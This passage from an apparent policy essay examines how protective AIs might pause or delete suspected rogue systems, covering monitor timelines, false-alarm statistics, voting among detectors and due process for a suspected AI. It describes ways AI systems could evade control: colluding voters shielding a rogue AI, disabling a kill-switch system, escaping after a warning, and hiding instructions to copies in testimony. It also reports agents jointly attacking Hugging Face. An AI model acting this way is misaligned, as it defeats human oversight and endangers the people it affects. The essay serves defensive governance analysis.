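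In *Striking First* (2008), Doyle offers standards that any of these bodies could use. He asks how much harm the threat would do, how likely it is, whether the response is legitimate, and whether the law favors the state that wants to act. Legitimacy includes whether force is necessary and proportionate. He wants states to go to the Security Council first, but would let them act alone if the Council is deadlocked and they can meet the standards. The chip order might score high on possible harm, but it scores low on likelihood, and humans could hold the delivery without a strike. The drafters of the human–AI agreement could help settle the legal question by banning concealment, which would make a secret order illegal.

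The 2025 draft superintelligence agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues applies similar ideas to AI. Article XI sets out how to settle disputes about compliance. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions can include cyberattacks and destroying hardware, but they must be necessary and proportionate. Governments should try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. A government that acts must explain publicly what it is doing and what would make it stop.

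Although the agreement is international, Article XII leaves the decision to strike largely to individual governments, and other members review it later. This speeds up a response and avoids a veto, but a government could still act on its own bad intelligence, as in 2003. The article is also aimed at states and the people they govern. Drafters adapting it to a capped AI would have to decide whether the AI could invoke the dispute procedure or could only be the target.

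### Decisions that take minutes

None of these institutions could respond in time to an attack that takes ten minutes. The protective AI could, and AI companies are already giving their monitors some authority to act on their own. OpenAI has tested a monitor that can pause a model's session without human approval, and the user then decides whether to resume. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

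Deciding whether to act is the slow part of stopping an attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and refer suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity, so an attack could run for about an hour before anyone stopped it. OpenAI's plan for autonomous shutdown in severe cases could remove the 30 minutes allotted to staff.

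People who argue against removing humans from strike decisions usually cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he said later that he had never been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

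If Petrov had followed OpenAI's rule, he would have reported an attack, because he could not prove in time that the alarm was false. But his caution would be a bad rule for OpenAI, because staff who waited for proof could leave dangerous agents running. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before they attacked Hugging Face. Petrov's superiors might have started a nuclear war over a false alarm, while OpenAI's staff would only interrupt a computation. People should have to confirm an alarm before anyone takes an irreversible action, but a short pause can come before confirmation.

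Letting a protective AI pause systems on its own may do little harm. The detector in the earlier example flagged 999 innocent systems among 100,000. If it paused each of them for half an hour while people investigated, they would lose about 500 hours of work in total, or 18 seconds per monitored system. The harm stays small only if nothing urgent depends on the paused systems, so the agreement should list the systems that need a backup before they can be paused.

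Human review can also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Most of these alarms are false, so a reviewer could dismiss every one without checking and usually be right. Petrov was useful because he had a second source, the ground radar, and a good idea of what a real attack would look like. A reviewer who only reads the protective AI's explanation of its own alarm has neither an independent source nor that knowledge.

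Automatic pauses also carry risks. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails, which prevents an agent from escaping by disabling it. But an attacker could then shut down OpenAI's models by disabling Control Room. Two protective AIs that worked for rival governments might also pause each other's systems, each treating the other's pause as an attack. Humans could limit the damage by letting a protective AI pause only systems covered by the agreement and requiring a human decision before it pauses another protective AI.

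Authority can then pass to slower and more independent bodies as time allows. For example, the protective AI could pause the suspected system for one hour, an agency could extend the pause to three days, and only a court could extend it further or permit deletion. If the pause ended automatically after an hour, an attacker could defeat it by keeping the agency's staff from reaching their computers. A pause that continued until a person ended it would be safer, with a second duty officer on call in case the first could not respond.

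### Who checks the protective AI

A protective AI that can pause other systems could abuse that power or come under the control of somebody who would. Bengio proposes a network of independent laboratories to prevent any one system or owner from becoming dominant. The laboratories would be in several democratic countries and share their discoveries, so if one produced a rogue AI, the others would have defensive AIs at least as capable. He wants the laboratories to be nonprofit because investors would push for products. Governments would provide most of their funding but would not control them. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

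This would have removed some of the conflicts of interest in the Fable case, where a competitor supplied the evidence. But the laboratories would be hard to hold to account. Bengio would keep their defensive methods secret so that rogue AIs could not learn to evade them, and a court cannot easily test evidence from a secret method. Laboratories that share discoveries and use each other's methods may also end up with the same blind spots.

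Bengio proposed the laboratories as a way to develop defenses, but the laboratories' AIs could also vote on whether to strike. Suppose five protective AIs each flag 80 percent of rogue systems and 1 percent of innocent ones, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed out of five | Guilty systems caught | Innocent systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| Three | 94% | 0.001% |
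| Five | 33% | Almost none |

If 1 system in 1,000 is rogue, a system that three of the five flag is about 99 percent likely to be rogue, compared with 7.4 percent after a single alarm. One vote might be enough for a brief pause, but deletion should require more votes and a human decision.

As with a second detector, the improvement depends on the systems making their errors independently. If half of each system's false alarms come from a flaw that all five share, a majority vote means only about a 16 percent chance of guilt. The five systems should therefore come from different developers and monitor different things.

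Voting is also vulnerable to collusion. If two of the five systems secretly sided with a rogue AI, the other three would all have to recognize it, and their chance of doing so would be only 51 percent. The two could also vote to condemn an innocent rival. They would then need only one mistaken vote from the other three, so the rival's chance of conviction would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 percent. Somebody therefore has to test the voters regularly with known cases and investigate any pair that makes the same unusual mistakes.

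Review after the fact should cover decisions to hold back as well as strikes. Officials will learn to ignore alarms if they face an inquiry only after a wrongful pause, or to pause everything if they face one only after a missed attack. Reviewers also need the authority, which the WMD Commission lacked, to investigate how leaders used the evidence.

Operators of protective AIs would have a further reason to be careful if they had to compensate the innocent systems and bystanders they harmed. With the earlier figures, an operator who bore only a tenth of that harm would find it worthwhile to destroy every known copy of a system at about a 3 percent chance of guilt. Full compensation would raise that threshold back to 27 percent. The operator should pay both the users who lost service and the AI itself, so that a system that had complied would not be worse off for complying. Money cannot compensate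 an AI that no longer exists, which is another reason to keep a complete copy.

### Whether the suspected AI should be heard

Under the June order and the AI Kill Switch Act, only companies can object. A company's interests can differ from those of its AI. The company might agree to delete a suspected system to get its other products back online, even if it thought the system was innocent. In a human–AI agreement, the AI is a party, and it may be the only one that can explain the payment for the chips.

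A warning before the strike would give a guilty system time to escape. A capable AI might also persuade the people who question it, or use its testimony to send instructions to hidden copies. Most of these dangers disappear if humans pause the system first and then question a stored copy on an isolated machine. They should ask for written answers and give weight only to claims that somebody else can check.

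Suppose investigators think there is a 30 percent chance that the system is guilty. An innocent system has only a 60 percent chance of offering an explanation that survives checking, because it may not know who placed the order. A guilty one has a 5 percent chance of inventing such an explanation. If the system's explanation holds up, the probability of guilt falls to about 3 percent. If it has none, the probability rises to about 50 percent. That is still below the 70 percent that the schedule requires for deletion, so an innocent system would not be deleted just because it could not explain the order. A moving speech that a guilty system could give just as well should not change the estimate.

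The suspected system can answer properly only if it knows the evidence against it, but some of that evidence would reveal how the monitors work. British immigration courts face a similar problem in national security cases, so they use special advocates, lawyers who can see the secret evidence and challenge it on a person's behalf but generally cannot discuss it with that person. A suspected AI could have a human advocate with the same access, helped by a protective AI that had no part in the original alarm. The advocate could at least ask the cloud company who else had used the account, even if the system never learned how the monitor had found the order.
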